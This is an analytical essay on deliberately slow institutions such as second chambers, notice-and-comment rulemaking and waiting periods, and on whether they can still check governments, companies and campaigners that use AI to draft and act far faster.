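# Deliberately slow institutions as models for pacing AI-enabled decisions

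## What deliberately slow institutions are and why AI raises questions about them

A deliberately slow institution is a public body or procedure whose rules make a decision take longer than the work alone would require, so that people can examine, contest and change it before it is settled. This added time is deliberation time. Examples include parliaments with two chambers and US federal rulemaking, in which an agency normally publishes a proposal, collects public comments and only then issues the final rule, a process that takes months or years. In early 2026 Gregory Zerzan, general counsel of the US Department of Transportation, told colleagues that getting a draft rule out of Gemini, Google's AI model, should take no more than 20 minutes, according to meeting notes that ProPublica reviewed.

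Estimates of how long a rule usually takes vary, partly because researchers pick different rules and start counting at different points. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, looked at 16 rules in 2009 and found an average of about four years, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, counted from a rule's first listing in the government's regulatory agenda and found about 2.5 years for economically significant rules, and almost four at the Environmental Protection Agency, according to a summary in Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives a median of only 13 months. Its figures also include four workplace-safety rules that took a decade on average.

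### Designed delay and ordinary slowness

Only part of that time is deliberate. Some of it is backlog, because there are too few lawyers and economists for the number of files, and some is incompetence. A rough test is whether the delay would shrink if the office doubled its staff. A backlog would shrink, but a bill that must by law wait 14 days between two votes would still have to wait 14 days. ProPublica reports that the Department of Transportation had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, in the first year of Donald Trump's second presidency. If rules now take longer there because it has too few lawyers, that delay was not planned as a safeguard.

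It is not always clear whether an institution is slow by design. Officials told GAO that two older statutes, one on paperwork and one on the burdens that rules place on small businesses and other small entities, generally required more resources than newer White House requirements did. Legislators added those steps deliberately, but they did not decide how many months each should take. According to the Cato Institute, the workplace-safety agency moves at a deliberate pace because it expects industry to resist almost every rule. That pace is the agency's choice rather than a waiting period set by law.

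Unplanned slowness matters here because AI is likely to remove it first. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) suggests that American checks and balances may rest on technological assumptions that AI will displace. One such assumption is plausibly that writing a rule takes skilled people a long time. While that held, nobody needed a law to stop an agency from proposing 500 rules in a month. The paper does not treat all friction as valuable, and it leaves open when friction from human decision-making is essential to liberty. *Decision Time* (Susser, 2022) similarly argues that the speed of automated decisions in general is not always bad but is not neutral either, and that designers sometimes have good reason to add a delay.

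### The designs

In a legislature with two chambers, a bill must also pass the second chamber, which makes that chamber a veto player, meaning a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. When a bill must have multiple readings, the same chamber considers it several times, often with a minimum interval between readings. A supermajority rule requires a larger share of the votes than a simple majority, such as three fifths or two thirds. The filibuster in the US Senate has this effect because ending debate on most bills takes 60 of 100 votes. Some constitutions can be amended only after repeated votes, or only after voters have elected a new parliament between the first vote and the last.

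Other designs apply to agencies or to laws already in force. The federal notice-and-comment procedure described above also requires an agency to answer significant comments before it finalizes a rule. A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless legislators renew it. A mandatory review period requires that a set time pass, or that a review occur by a set date, before an act may begin or continue.

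Many of these designs allow the delay to be bypassed. GAO's *Agencies Continue to Use Good Cause and Other Mechanisms* (2026) explains that a US agency can skip notice and comment when it finds good cause, meaning that the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. An agency can also issue an interim final rule and invite comments after the rule takes effect.

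### Delay before an act and review after it

Suppose a town wants neighbours to have a say before anyone fells an old oak. It can require the owner to put up a notice and wait 30 days before cutting. This is a suspensive delay, a waiting period during which the proposed act has no effect. Or the town can let the owner cut first, hear complaints later and fine anyone who broke the rules. This is after-the-fact review, a check that begins once the act has taken effect. For a dispute about the colour of a fence, the two methods would have similar results, since the owner can repaint. But by the time anyone hears a complaint about the oak, the felling is an accomplished fact, an act whose effects are hard or impossible to undo when the check responds.

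If the owner has a crew that can clear a hundred trees in a morning, the 30-day wait still protects every tree for 30 days, whereas an inspection after the felling comes too late to save any of them. But if a hundred notices go up on the same day, the neighbours have the same 30 days to read them all, so they have less time to deliberate about each tree. A fixed waiting period does not limit how often decisions are made. Susser distinguishes this frequency from the duration of a decision, and notes that the shorter a process is, the more often it can run in a given period.

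US law contains a suspensive delay of this sort. The Congressional Review Act requires at least 60 days before a major rule, broadly one with large economic effects, can take effect, so that Congress has time to consider it. The start of this period can be unclear. Officials at four agencies told GAO they found it hard to tell what counts as the date on which Congress receives a rule, and the Department of Energy sets some effective dates at 75 days to leave a margin. GAO suggests that Congress define receipt more precisely. Without a clearer definition, an agency in a hurry could interpret the starting point in its own favour.

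Courts can delay government acts as well as review them afterward. A lawsuit against an agency usually begins after the agency has acted, but a judge can issue an injunction, an order that halts the act while the case runs. This is close to a suspensive delay, but it only works if the judge issues the order in time. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that AI systems able to decide and act at superhuman pace and scale could erode courts' ability to intervene. Injured citizens would then have to rely on remedies after the fact, which are harder to secure, especially against the federal government, and may be completely inadequate.

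### Who the fast actors are

A fast actor is a government, company, group or person whose use of AI lets it prepare or carry out decisions much faster than those meant to check it. The definition is relative, so an agency that drafts rules in 20 minutes is not a fast actor if the public, Congress and the courts can study those rules just as quickly.

Executives are the most obvious candidates to gain power from AI. Susser draws on the political theorist William Scheuerman, who argues that the legislature was meant to work slowly and make stable laws people could plan around, while the executive was meant to act quickly. As social life speeds up, on this account, power shifts towards the executive. O'Keefe and colleagues start from the hypothesis that AI will have the same effect. A president could direct obedient AI agents instead of a fragmented bureaucracy, whereas Congress has to find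 agreement among its members before it can act. According to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, proposed in 2025 to use a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations. But O'Keefe and colleagues describe government adoption of software as slow and clumsy, and as of May 2026 they did not think AI had yet transformed the executive branch.

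Companies can move faster, and most of the designs above do not apply to their internal decisions. The evidence closest to an inside view comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had access to the AI company's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), whose title refers to recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI, reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the gain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. Outsiders who want to check the company's pace therefore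 have little to rely on beyond METR's word.

Organized campaigners are a third kind of fast actor, because AI lets a small group produce letters, comments and draft amendments in bulk. Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, told a panel that agencies also already use AI to sort the thousands of comments some proposals attract, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026).

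A country's procedures do not bind foreign states, so a second reading or comment period cannot slow them. Foreign states affect those procedures indirectly, because when one government acts quickly, another has a reason to skip its own delays. One trend that would expand executive power, according to O'Keefe and colleagues, is a growing reliance on emergency powers to respond to fast-moving, AI-driven security threats.

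### How quickly AI capability moves

The usual yardstick is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to the agent, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

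P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t))),

where t is the human time for a task, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The figure measures how hard a task the agent can manage. It is not a measure of how long the agent runs, and on tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people.

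In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would double 6.7 times during the two-year term of a US House member, a roughly hundredfold increase. Under the older long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months, it would have grown by a factor of 11 to 16.

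| Interval | Length | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Growth in time horizon if the pace holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum delay for a major US rule | 60 days | 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| Median federal rule (Cato Institute) | 13 months | 3.6 | 12 times |
| One term of the US House | 24 months | 6.7 | 100 times |
| Economically significant rule (Public Citizen) | 30 months | 8.3 | 320 times |

On these numbers, a rule about AI could easily be out of date by the time it takes effect, which is a real drawback of delay. The estimated doubling time looks robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.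 It is less clear what a doubling means. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that the step from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. A hundred times 27 hours is also well over a year of full-time work, and a researcher at METR (2026) warned in January that speculation about what horizons in that range imply is fraught.

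Benchmarks can overstate how well AI handles real work, which is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of AI time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. AI's judgment also lags. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

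### Task speed and political speed

None of these figures measures how fast anyone can get a decision through the political process. METR's test tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long work requires collaboration, as the researcher at METR points out. In Zerzan's own timetable, the draft takes 20 minutes, but the goal for getting from an idea to a complete draft ready for White House review is 30 days, more than 2,000 times as long. Review, public comment and the final rule come after that.

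When AI speeds up drafting, how much sooner a decision is made depends on how many other people have to agree to it. A company changing its own product needs few people's approval, as does a president instructing an agency under existing powers. A legislature that wants to respond needs a majority, often in two chambers, and AI can help it write the bill sooner without making its members agree sooner. I therefore expect the gap in speed between those who act and those who check them to widen, even if every institution has the same software.

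The question is whether deliberately slow institutions can constrain fast actors. An actor can avoid a delay by using an emergency exception or by acting where no public procedure applies. It can also wait out the delay but defeat its purpose by submitting more material than anyone can read before it ends.

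## How delay can improve a decision, and what it costs

Whether an evasion matters depends on what the delay was for. Filing ten thousand pages on the first day of a 30-day wait largely defeats the wait if it is meant to give people time to read the proposal, but makes little difference if it is meant to let an angry majority calm down. Defenders of delay have had several such purposes in mind, and each depends on something different happening during the wait.

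### Letting passions cool

The most familiar argument for delay is that it gives anger and panic time to subside. Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 63*, defended the proposed US Senate partly on these grounds. He argued that passion, or the lies of self-interested men, may at times lead the public to demand measures it will later regret. A calmer body can then "suspend the blow meditated by the people against themselves" until reason returns. Madison's example was Athens, which condemned citizens to drink hemlock one day and voted them statues the next, when the executions could not be undone.

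Elster (2007) points out in *Explaining Social Behavior* that emotions tend to have a short half-life, so any obstacle to acting on them at once may be enough to let them fade. If anger halves every three days, only about a thousandth of it is left after a 30-day wait. But if a campaign renews the anger every morning, the wait achieves nothing. Madison thought that people spread over a large country were less prone to sudden passions but might also remain under the influence of misrepresentations for longer. A cooling-off period has to outlast the campaign as well as the emotion, and AI makes it cheaper to keep a campaign going.

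Elster adds that public authorities make people wait before certain important decisions, but that people rarely impose such waits on themselves. This fits poorly with a popular account of constitutions as promises that a nation makes to itself while it is calm. The account is usually illustrated by Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) traces the political analogy back at least to Spinoza, who cited Persian kings with no power to repeal established laws, but the book's preface largely gives up the analogy. The historian Jens Arup Seip had objected that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others. Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than the older view, and notes that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears.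 A delay may thus be a way for one group to restrain another, even if its defenders say it gives people time to calm down.

Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the story, his earlier judgment is the sound one, and the ropes protect it from his later one. A waiting period relies on the opposite assumption, that people will judge better at the end of the wait than at the start. This is often true, but not always. If legislators calmly agree on a careful bill and a panic breaks out in the third week of a compulsory four-week wait, the wait has made the decision worse.

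### What waiting is worth when the facts are uncertain

Delay can also help people who are perfectly calm, because they may learn something. Suppose a government is considering an irreversible act, such as flooding a valley for a reservoir. The act will turn out to be worth +100 with probability 0.6 and −120 with probability 0.4. If the government acts now, the expected value is

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12.

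Now suppose that waiting costs 10 and reveals the truth. The government then floods the valley only in the good case, and in the bad case it does nothing and loses only the cost of the wait. Waiting is worth

0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50.

More generally, if waiting costs c, it is worth 60 − c, which is more than 12 as long as c is below 48. That 48 is the expected loss (0.4 × 120) that the information lets the government avoid.

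If no information arrives, the government faces the same gamble after the wait but has lost 10 by waiting, so waiting is worth only 2. Real information is usually somewhere between useless and perfect. Suppose a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the truth is good or bad. Waiting for it is worth 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 48 − 10 = 28.4, which is more than the 12 from acting now. The study has to be right at least about 65% of the time to justify the wait.

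The answer also depends on how easily the act can be undone. Suppose that the government can act now and undo the act if it learns that the bad case is true, at a total cost of r, including any harm done in the meantime. Acting now is then worth 60 − 0.4r. If r is zero, that is 10 more than waiting is worth, and waiting is better only if r is above 25. This is why a town can let owners paint their fences first and hear complaints later, but would be unwise to let them cut down old oaks before hearing complaints.

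| Situation | Value of acting now | Value of waiting at a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, waiting reveals the truth | 12 | 50 |
| Irreversible, waiting yields a study that is right 80% of the time | 12 | 28.4 |
| Irreversible, no information arrives | 12 | 2 |
| Reversible at a cost of 25, truth emerges either way | 50 | 50 |
| Reversible for free, truth emerges either way | 60 | 50 |

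Frank Fagan and Urmee Khan summarize a 2004 model that applies similar reasoning to legislation. In the model, lawmakers delay a rule to the extent that they cannot recover the cost of making it, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the rule's value is rising, and its immediate benefits are small. On a fast-moving subject such as AI, certainty may not grow, because what officials learn in the first year may no longer be true in the second. Waiting then delays the rule's benefits but teaches officials little that is still useful.

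### When the people who wait have to vote

In *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, Messner and Polborn (2012) show that a group can lose from having the option to wait. A single decision-maker with foresight cannot, because they can always choose not to use it. In the model, voters decide on an irreversible project that lasts two periods. Each voter knows what the project would bring them in the first period but learns about the second only if the group postpones the decision.

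Three voters are deciding on a project that could run this year and next. Each year it would cost each voter 0.2 and give each, with even odds, a benefit of either 1 or nothing. If the vote is now or never, even voters who would get nothing this year vote yes, because they would lose 0.2 this year but expect to gain 0.3 next year, a net gain of 0.1. If they can postpone the vote, they will, because they avoid this year's loss and can expect 0.275 from next year's vote. So whenever at least two voters would get nothing this year, they delay a project that is good for the group. The option to postpone lowers the average voter's expected gain from 0.60 to 0.56.

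Waiting does a different kind of harm when a project is expensive. If the project costs 0.8 a year, all three voters would reject it in a now-or-never vote, because even a lucky voter gains 0.2 now and expects to lose 0.3 next year. But if they vote next year, two lucky voters can approve the project and gain 0.2 each, while the third loses 0.8.

Other projects do benefit from the wait, but across the range of projects, Messner and Polborn find that society is often worse off for having the option, even under the best possible majority rule, which is a supermajority of between about 64% and two thirds in their main case. This is because voters learn about their own gains and vote accordingly. The model leaves out anger, persuasion and payments from winners to losers, so it does not refute Madison. But it shows that new information is not enough to make waiting worthwhile, because the people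 who receive it also need some reason to consider each other's losses.

### Giving affected people time to object

Officials can rely on other people to find some problems. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for Congress to oversee agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems on its own initiative by examining a sample of what agencies do. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and organized groups examine agency decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and it steps in when they complain. Fire-alarm oversight takes legislators much less effort and uses the knowledge of the people affected by the decisions.

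Fire-alarm oversight takes time because someone has to notice an agency's proposal, understand how it would affect them, find others in the same position and reach a person with the power to respond. According to The Regulatory Review's *How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?* (2020), a key insight of a later article by McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast was that delay is built into the regulatory process on purpose, partly at the request of legislators. On this view, slow rulemaking gives a legislator's supporters a chance to complain before the agency decides.

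This helps some people much more than others. A trade association with a lawyer who reads every federal notice can object within days. A million customers who would each lose ten dollars may never hear about the rule, and doubling the comment period would not help them much. So the alarm tends to alert Congress to harm to groups that were already organized. Even those groups will miss some of it if proposals arrive faster than they can read them, as with the hundred tree-felling notices.

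### Choosing before anyone knows who will benefit

Delay may also affect how officials choose in the first place. The Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution prevents a law changing congressional pay from taking effect until after the next House election. Members can still vote for a raise, but some of them will have left Congress by the time it takes effect. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule calls such provisions veil-of-ignorance rules, after the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment about choosing principles for a society without knowing one's own place in it. These rules make officials less sure whether they will gain or lose from a decision, so self-interest is less useful as a guide.

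Without a veil, officials can write rules that favor themselves. In France in April 1814, after Napoleon's defeat, his senate had the bargaining power to propose a constitution and knew exactly who would benefit from it. The senators drafted strong political powers and extravagant economic privileges for themselves (Elster, 2015, *The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making*). The public was so indignant that Louis XVIII could defeat their ambitions. But officials who can see their interests do not always follow them. Elster's examples include the German Social Democrats, who in 1919 knowingly accepted an electoral disadvantage when they wrote votes for women into the Weimar constitution.

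A short delay creates little uncertainty about whom a law will help or hurt. If a law takes effect in 60 days, everyone knows who will be in office. The delay has to run past an election whose result is in doubt, and even then a party confident of winning will feel little uncertainty. Fagan's *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules* discusses "sunrise" rules, which postpone the start of a controversial policy on the theory that lawmakers may accept a difficult reform if it starts later. They may accept it because they cannot tell whom it will hurt, or because they can tell that it will hurt their successors. Only the first reason makes the choice more impartial.

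Timing rules are common throughout the law. In *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, Gersen and Posner (2007) argue that the timing of a law can matter as much as its content, because it determines when the costs and benefits arrive and therefore which groups, citizens and officials receive them. They defend timing rules as a way to reduce agency problems, both within the legislature and between the legislature and the public. Agency problems arise when people entrusted with a decision serve themselves instead of those they represent. Gersen and Posner also think timing rules can correct faults in deliberation. However, someone usually loses from a delay, because it changes who receives the costs and benefits.

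### Who pays for the wait

While a decision waits, the existing state of affairs continues. This harms the people who need the change but not those who are content without it, and a company that profits from the delay may earn enough each month to pay the lawyers who prolong it. If a safety rule would prevent 200 deaths a year, delaying it by 60 days would lead to about 33 more deaths. This harm is the amount c in the reservoir example, and in a crisis it can easily exceed the value of anything officials might learn by waiting. The people who set the waiting period may put c too low if they are not the ones at risk.

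*The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley, 2019) makes the fullest argument against procedural delay in US administration. Administrative law affects the pace of government action, and that action allocates resources, risk and power, so no choice of procedure is neutral. Stricter court review of new regulations, for example, tends to help those with the most to lose from those regulations. Bagley's main example is the Regulatory Accountability Act, a 2017 bill that would have required oral hearings with cross-examination for high-impact rules, made rigorous cost-benefit analysis a legal requirement and let courts enforce these requirements. In Bagley's account, Republicans backed such proposals so that agencies would struggle to act or give up before they started. Democrats objected that the bill would hamstring agencies, but they did not ask whether existing procedures already did so.

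Bagley attributes this to the beliefs that strict procedure makes a powerful bureaucracy legitimate and that it keeps agencies from serving special interests. He argues that both beliefs are overstated. Procedure plays some role in legitimacy and in limiting special interests, but less directly than lawyers assume, and it may make both problems worse. An agency that cannot get anything done loses legitimacy, and a well-funded industry can make better use of a complicated process than the public can. This argument has since spread beyond law schools. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, reports that it has been embraced by writers who want government to build and deliver more, such as Ezra Klein and Jen Pahlka.

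Bagley's argument is strongest against procedures that create work. A hearing with cross-examination takes staff time that the agency could spend on another rule, and each new requirement gives opponents something to sue over. A fixed 60-day wait does neither, although it still postpones the rule's benefits. AI weakens part of the argument if it lets an agency draft its analyses and its replies to objections in an afternoon, because paperwork will then take less staff time. Waiting periods and court cases will account for a larger share of the delay.

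Other checks may not be able to replace procedure. Bagley argues that with fewer procedural rules, Congress and the president could still restrain an agency. That does not help much when the president is pushing the agency to move fast, and Congress has to pass a law. Bagley knew in 2019 that liberals were using administrative law to resist the first Trump administration, and replied that presidents are temporary while administrative law lasts. But a president can take actions that cannot be reversed after leaving office. A better conclusion from the reservoir example is that the length of a delay should depend on how hard the act would be to undo, rather than on a general preference for more or less procedure.

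### Whether a faster society shifts power to executives

Delay can backfire even where it improves decisions if, as William Scheuerman argues, power shifts to executives as society speeds up. In Susser's summary, the shift happens because a faster world makes people care more about managing the present, which they expect executives to be good at, than about planning for the future. The sociologist Hartmut Rosa, whom Susser also discusses, adds that governments have more decisions to make and less time for each. If this is right, a parliament that insists on its full timetable may not slow anything down, because a minister will make the decision instead.

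*High Speed Society, Slow Motion Democracy*, a research proposal by the political scientist Van Kersbergen, argues that democracies face a dilemma. They can speed up by going around their own procedures, or keep those procedures and solve problems less effectively. Either course is likely to add to public disenchantment with democracy, which is already high. Van Kersbergen thinks the dilemma extends beyond emergencies, and gives generative AI as an example of a change that challenges existing rules without being a crisis.

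Van Kersbergen nonetheless considers work on how acceleration affects democracy, including Scheuerman's, too theoretical and speculative to inspire solid empirical research. He also argues that Rosa's theory does not specify what drives acceleration or how its parts are connected, and he proposes studying eight democracies to find out. Until someone does, it is hard to separate the effect of speed from the effects of wars, party discipline or presidential ambition, which could also strengthen an executive. Susser instead replies that acceleration is not inevitable, because people largely control how their technologies affect the pace of life and can decide where speed is desirable.

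Even if Scheuerman is right about the direction of the shift, that does not mean legislatures should hurry. A delay that binds only the legislature gives anyone in a hurry a reason to go to the executive. It may be better to base the delay on the kind of act, so that a measure with irreversible effects has to wait whether it comes from a parliament or a president.

### Whether time produces reflection or only permits it

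Some judgments improve with time because new information arrives, even if nobody thinks any harder. Susser imagines a social media post in which one person threatens to kill another. Later posts might reveal that the two are friends and that the recipient had just lured the sender to a surprise party. A moderation system that rules on the threat within a second, however sophisticated, cannot consider those posts because nobody has written them yet. More time does not help when friends rely on a shared understanding that they never spell out, as they often do.

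Delay gives people time for moral reflection but does not make them reflect. Elster divides the motives of constitution-makers into reason, interest and passion, and holds that all conceptions of reason share a striving for impartiality, both between persons and over time. A waiting period works directly only on passion, which fades by itself. Interest does not fade, so a legislature that has calmed down after a month may still be selfish, and a lobby can use that month to organize.

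The effect of a delay can depend partly on what people have to do during it. Under what Elster calls the "consistency constraint", politicians who have publicly defended a proposal on principle must stick to that principle later, even when it goes against their interests. A proposal that fits its sponsor's interests too neatly may also fail to convince anyone, which gives the sponsor a reason to include other people's interests. Neither pressure depends on politicians becoming less selfish, but both require public argument, and the consistency constraint also requires a later occasion when someone can hold politicians to what they said. A rule provides for both if it makes officials explain themselves at the start of the wait and answer objections at the end, but not if it only sets the length of the wait.

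## Second chambers and veto players

A second chamber makes the sponsors of a bill defend it again, to people who did not write it. Members of the first chamber debate, amend and vote on the bill, which then goes through much the same stages in the other. If the second chamber changes even one clause, the two chambers have passed different bills and must agree on one text before it can become law.

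They often do this by shuttling. The bill goes back to the first chamber, which can accept the changes or return the bill with changes of its own. *Bicameralism* (1997), by the political scientists George Tsebelis and Jeannette Money, examines how chambers deal with each other in some fifty countries. Some countries allow one round, some two and some any number. The book gives France a prominent place because its rules are so complex. The French government can decide whether the two houses have equal power over a bill, and the shuttle can stop after one round or go on indefinitely.

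If the chambers still disagree, a conference committee with members from both may negotiate a compromise. The chambers then vote on the compromise but cannot amend it, so, as Tsebelis and Money point out, a few people settle the details without new input from the rest. This saves time, but a clause that first appears in the committee's text gets much less scrutiny than one in the bill from the start. Some constitutions instead give one chamber the final word, as the UK's does for most bills.

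### Which changes two chambers will accept

Tsebelis's theory of veto players predicts how much a second chamber restricts what legislation can pass. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) counts institutions such as chambers as veto players, along with the parties whose agreement a government needs.

Suppose the law makes landlords give tenants 30 days' notice, and the first chamber would like 50. If it judges proposals by how close they are to 50, it will accept any change to between 30 and 70 days. A second chamber that would like 40 days will accept anything between 30 and 50, so only changes in that range can pass both. The diagram shows the range that both chambers accept for several possible second chambers.

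```
Days' notice              20      30      40      50      60      70
First chamber alone               [===============================]
Second chamber at 50              [===============================]
Second chamber at 40              [===============]
Second chamber at 35              [=======]
Second chamber at 25              | no change can pass
```

The range shrinks as the chambers' preferences grow further apart. If the second chamber prefers 25 days, one chamber wants a longer period and the other a shorter one, so the law stays as it is. A second chamber that also prefers 50 days does not narrow the range. Further veto players have similar effects. With chambers at 50 and 40 days, a president who prefers 33 narrows the range to between 30 and 36. A president who prefers 45 leaves it unchanged, because they accept everything both chambers accept.

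Veto player theory addresses how much a law can change, not how long the change takes. Two chambers that agree can pass a bill in a day if their rules allow it, but a disagreement between them may block it indefinitely. A veto therefore creates time for deliberation only when someone objects, and it does not guarantee a minimum amount.

Vetoes that make laws hard to pass can even help someone who can act quickly, because they also make that person's decisions hard to reverse. Suppose a minister can set the notice period by order and moves it to 45 days. One chamber wants 50 days and will not vote to lower the period, and the other wants 40 and will not vote to raise it, so Parliament cannot replace the minister's choice.

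### Two chambers as a check on mistakes

According to Law & Liberty's *Blind Tradition?*, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that a second chamber representing the same people as the first was at best useless and at worst an obstacle to necessary laws. This fits the landlord example, where a like-minded second chamber changes nothing. But chambers also make mistakes, and James Wilson, a framer of the US Constitution, argued that two chambers can pool information better than one, even if they represent the same voters.

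*Bicameralism* (1992), by the legal scholar Saul Levmore, examines when two decisions are better than one. Levmore describes bicameral checks as a "stopping mechanism" against some interventions that a simple majority of legislators would support (quoted in Koenig 2001). Koenig also reports the political scientist William Riker's argument that two chambers slow down decisions prone to voting cycles but can still adopt efficient solutions promptly. In a voting cycle, one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, so no option can beat all the others and the result may depend on the order of the votes. If Riker is right, the delay falls mostly on bills without a stable majority behind them.

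Suppose a chamber passes a harmful bill with probability 0.4 and a good bill with probability 0.9. If a second chamber is just as fallible but judges independently, both pass a harmful bill with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and a good one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Adding the second chamber therefore stops 24 more of every 100 harmful bills and 9 more of every 100 good ones. If a typical good bill does as much good as a harmful one does harm, this is worthwhile when more than about 27% of bills are harmful, ignoring any harm from the delay.

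Now suppose that for half of the bills, both chambers rely on identical advice and so reach the same verdict. On those bills the second chamber catches nothing, and the share of harmful bills that pass rises to

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.28.

| | One chamber | Two independent chambers | Two chambers, shared advice on half of bills | Two chambers, shared advice on all bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
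| Harmful bills that pass | 40% | 16% | 28% | 40% |
| Good bills that pass | 90% | 81% | 85.5% | 90% |

If both chambers of a legislature used the same AI model, the second might catch fewer mistakes, even though bills would take just as long to pass through both. For example, staff in each chamber might ask the model to summarize a 900-page bill. If the summary left out a dangerous clause, neither chamber would notice.

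A good model might also make each chamber more accurate. But two independent chambers that each wrongly approve 40% of harmful bills together pass only 16% of them, so a model that both chambers relied on for every bill would have to wrongly approve fewer than 16% to do better. Lobbyists could also test draft clauses on the model until they found wording it failed to flag, which would then get past both chambers. Using two different models would help only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

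Reviewers can lose their independence without any software. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* describes a university department where documents went to many reviewers in turn and sometimes came back with glaring errors. Everyone seemed to assume that someone else would read them carefully. In the example above, if each chamber relaxed enough to pass 65% of harmful bills, 42% would get through both, which is more than one careful chamber would pass.

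A second opinion can also come from the same body later. Vermeule (2011) proposes that the US Supreme Court should create binding law only through two successive decisions. The same judges would probably repeat many of their mistakes, so this would work best if the court's members or the available evidence had changed between the two decisions.

### A power to delay instead of a veto

The UK's second chamber, the unelected House of Lords, lost its veto over most bills after it blocked the government's budget in 1909. The Parliament Act 1911 let it delay a bill by up to two years, and the Parliament Act 1949 cut this to one, according to UK Parliament. The Institute for Government says the basic rationale is that the Lords can ask the elected House of Commons to think again, but the Commons should ultimately get its way.

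The Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024) explains how the Commons can override the Lords. The Commons must pass a bill in two successive sessions of Parliament, which usually last about a year each, and send it to the Lords at least a month before each session ends. At least a year must also separate the Commons' first main debate on the bill in the first session from its final vote in the second. In effect, the Lords can delay a bill for at least 13 months. For bills that deal only with taxes and spending, the delay is one month.

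The House of Lords can delay most bills but not block them, and a government that drafts its bills with AI has to wait as long as any other. The Lords can, however, veto any bill to extend a Parliament beyond five years, so a Commons majority cannot wait out the 13-month delay and then postpone the next election. This fits the principle that acts which are hard to undo need stronger checks.

However, the delay gives the Commons more opportunity to reconsider a bill than to improve it. The bill must be essentially identical in both sessions, apart from updates to reflect the passage of time and some changes the Lords have made. The Commons can also suggest amendments to the Lords, but according to *The assisted dying bill* (England and Fox, 2026), it has formally done so only twice, and the Lords have never accepted one.

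The Commons has overridden the Lords in this way only seven times, most recently to pass the Hunting Act 2004. The delay probably matters more often than that, because the Lords know they can lose and often back down in the first session. The Hansard Society considers it impossible to estimate how often this happens.

One of the seven uses was to pass the 1949 Act. Clement Attlee's Labour government feared that the Lords would obstruct its plans to nationalize industries, so it waited out the longer delay to shorten it for later governments. Some constitutional lawyers doubted that this was legal, according to the House of Lords Library, but governments have since used the shorter delay to pass four more Acts. A delay offers limited protection if the people it restrains can use the same procedure to shorten it.

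A delay in the Lords gave the Commons time to change its mind about assisted dying. In 2025 the Commons passed a bill to legalize it in England and Wales by 23 votes, but the bill ran out of time in the Lords. *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (Pylas, 2026) reports that the Commons rejected an almost identical bill on 11 September 2026, by 286 votes to 270. The government was neutral and members voted according to their consciences, so a change in party instructions does not explain the reversal. Members may have found the objections more convincing, disliked the idea of overriding the Lords, or had other reasons.

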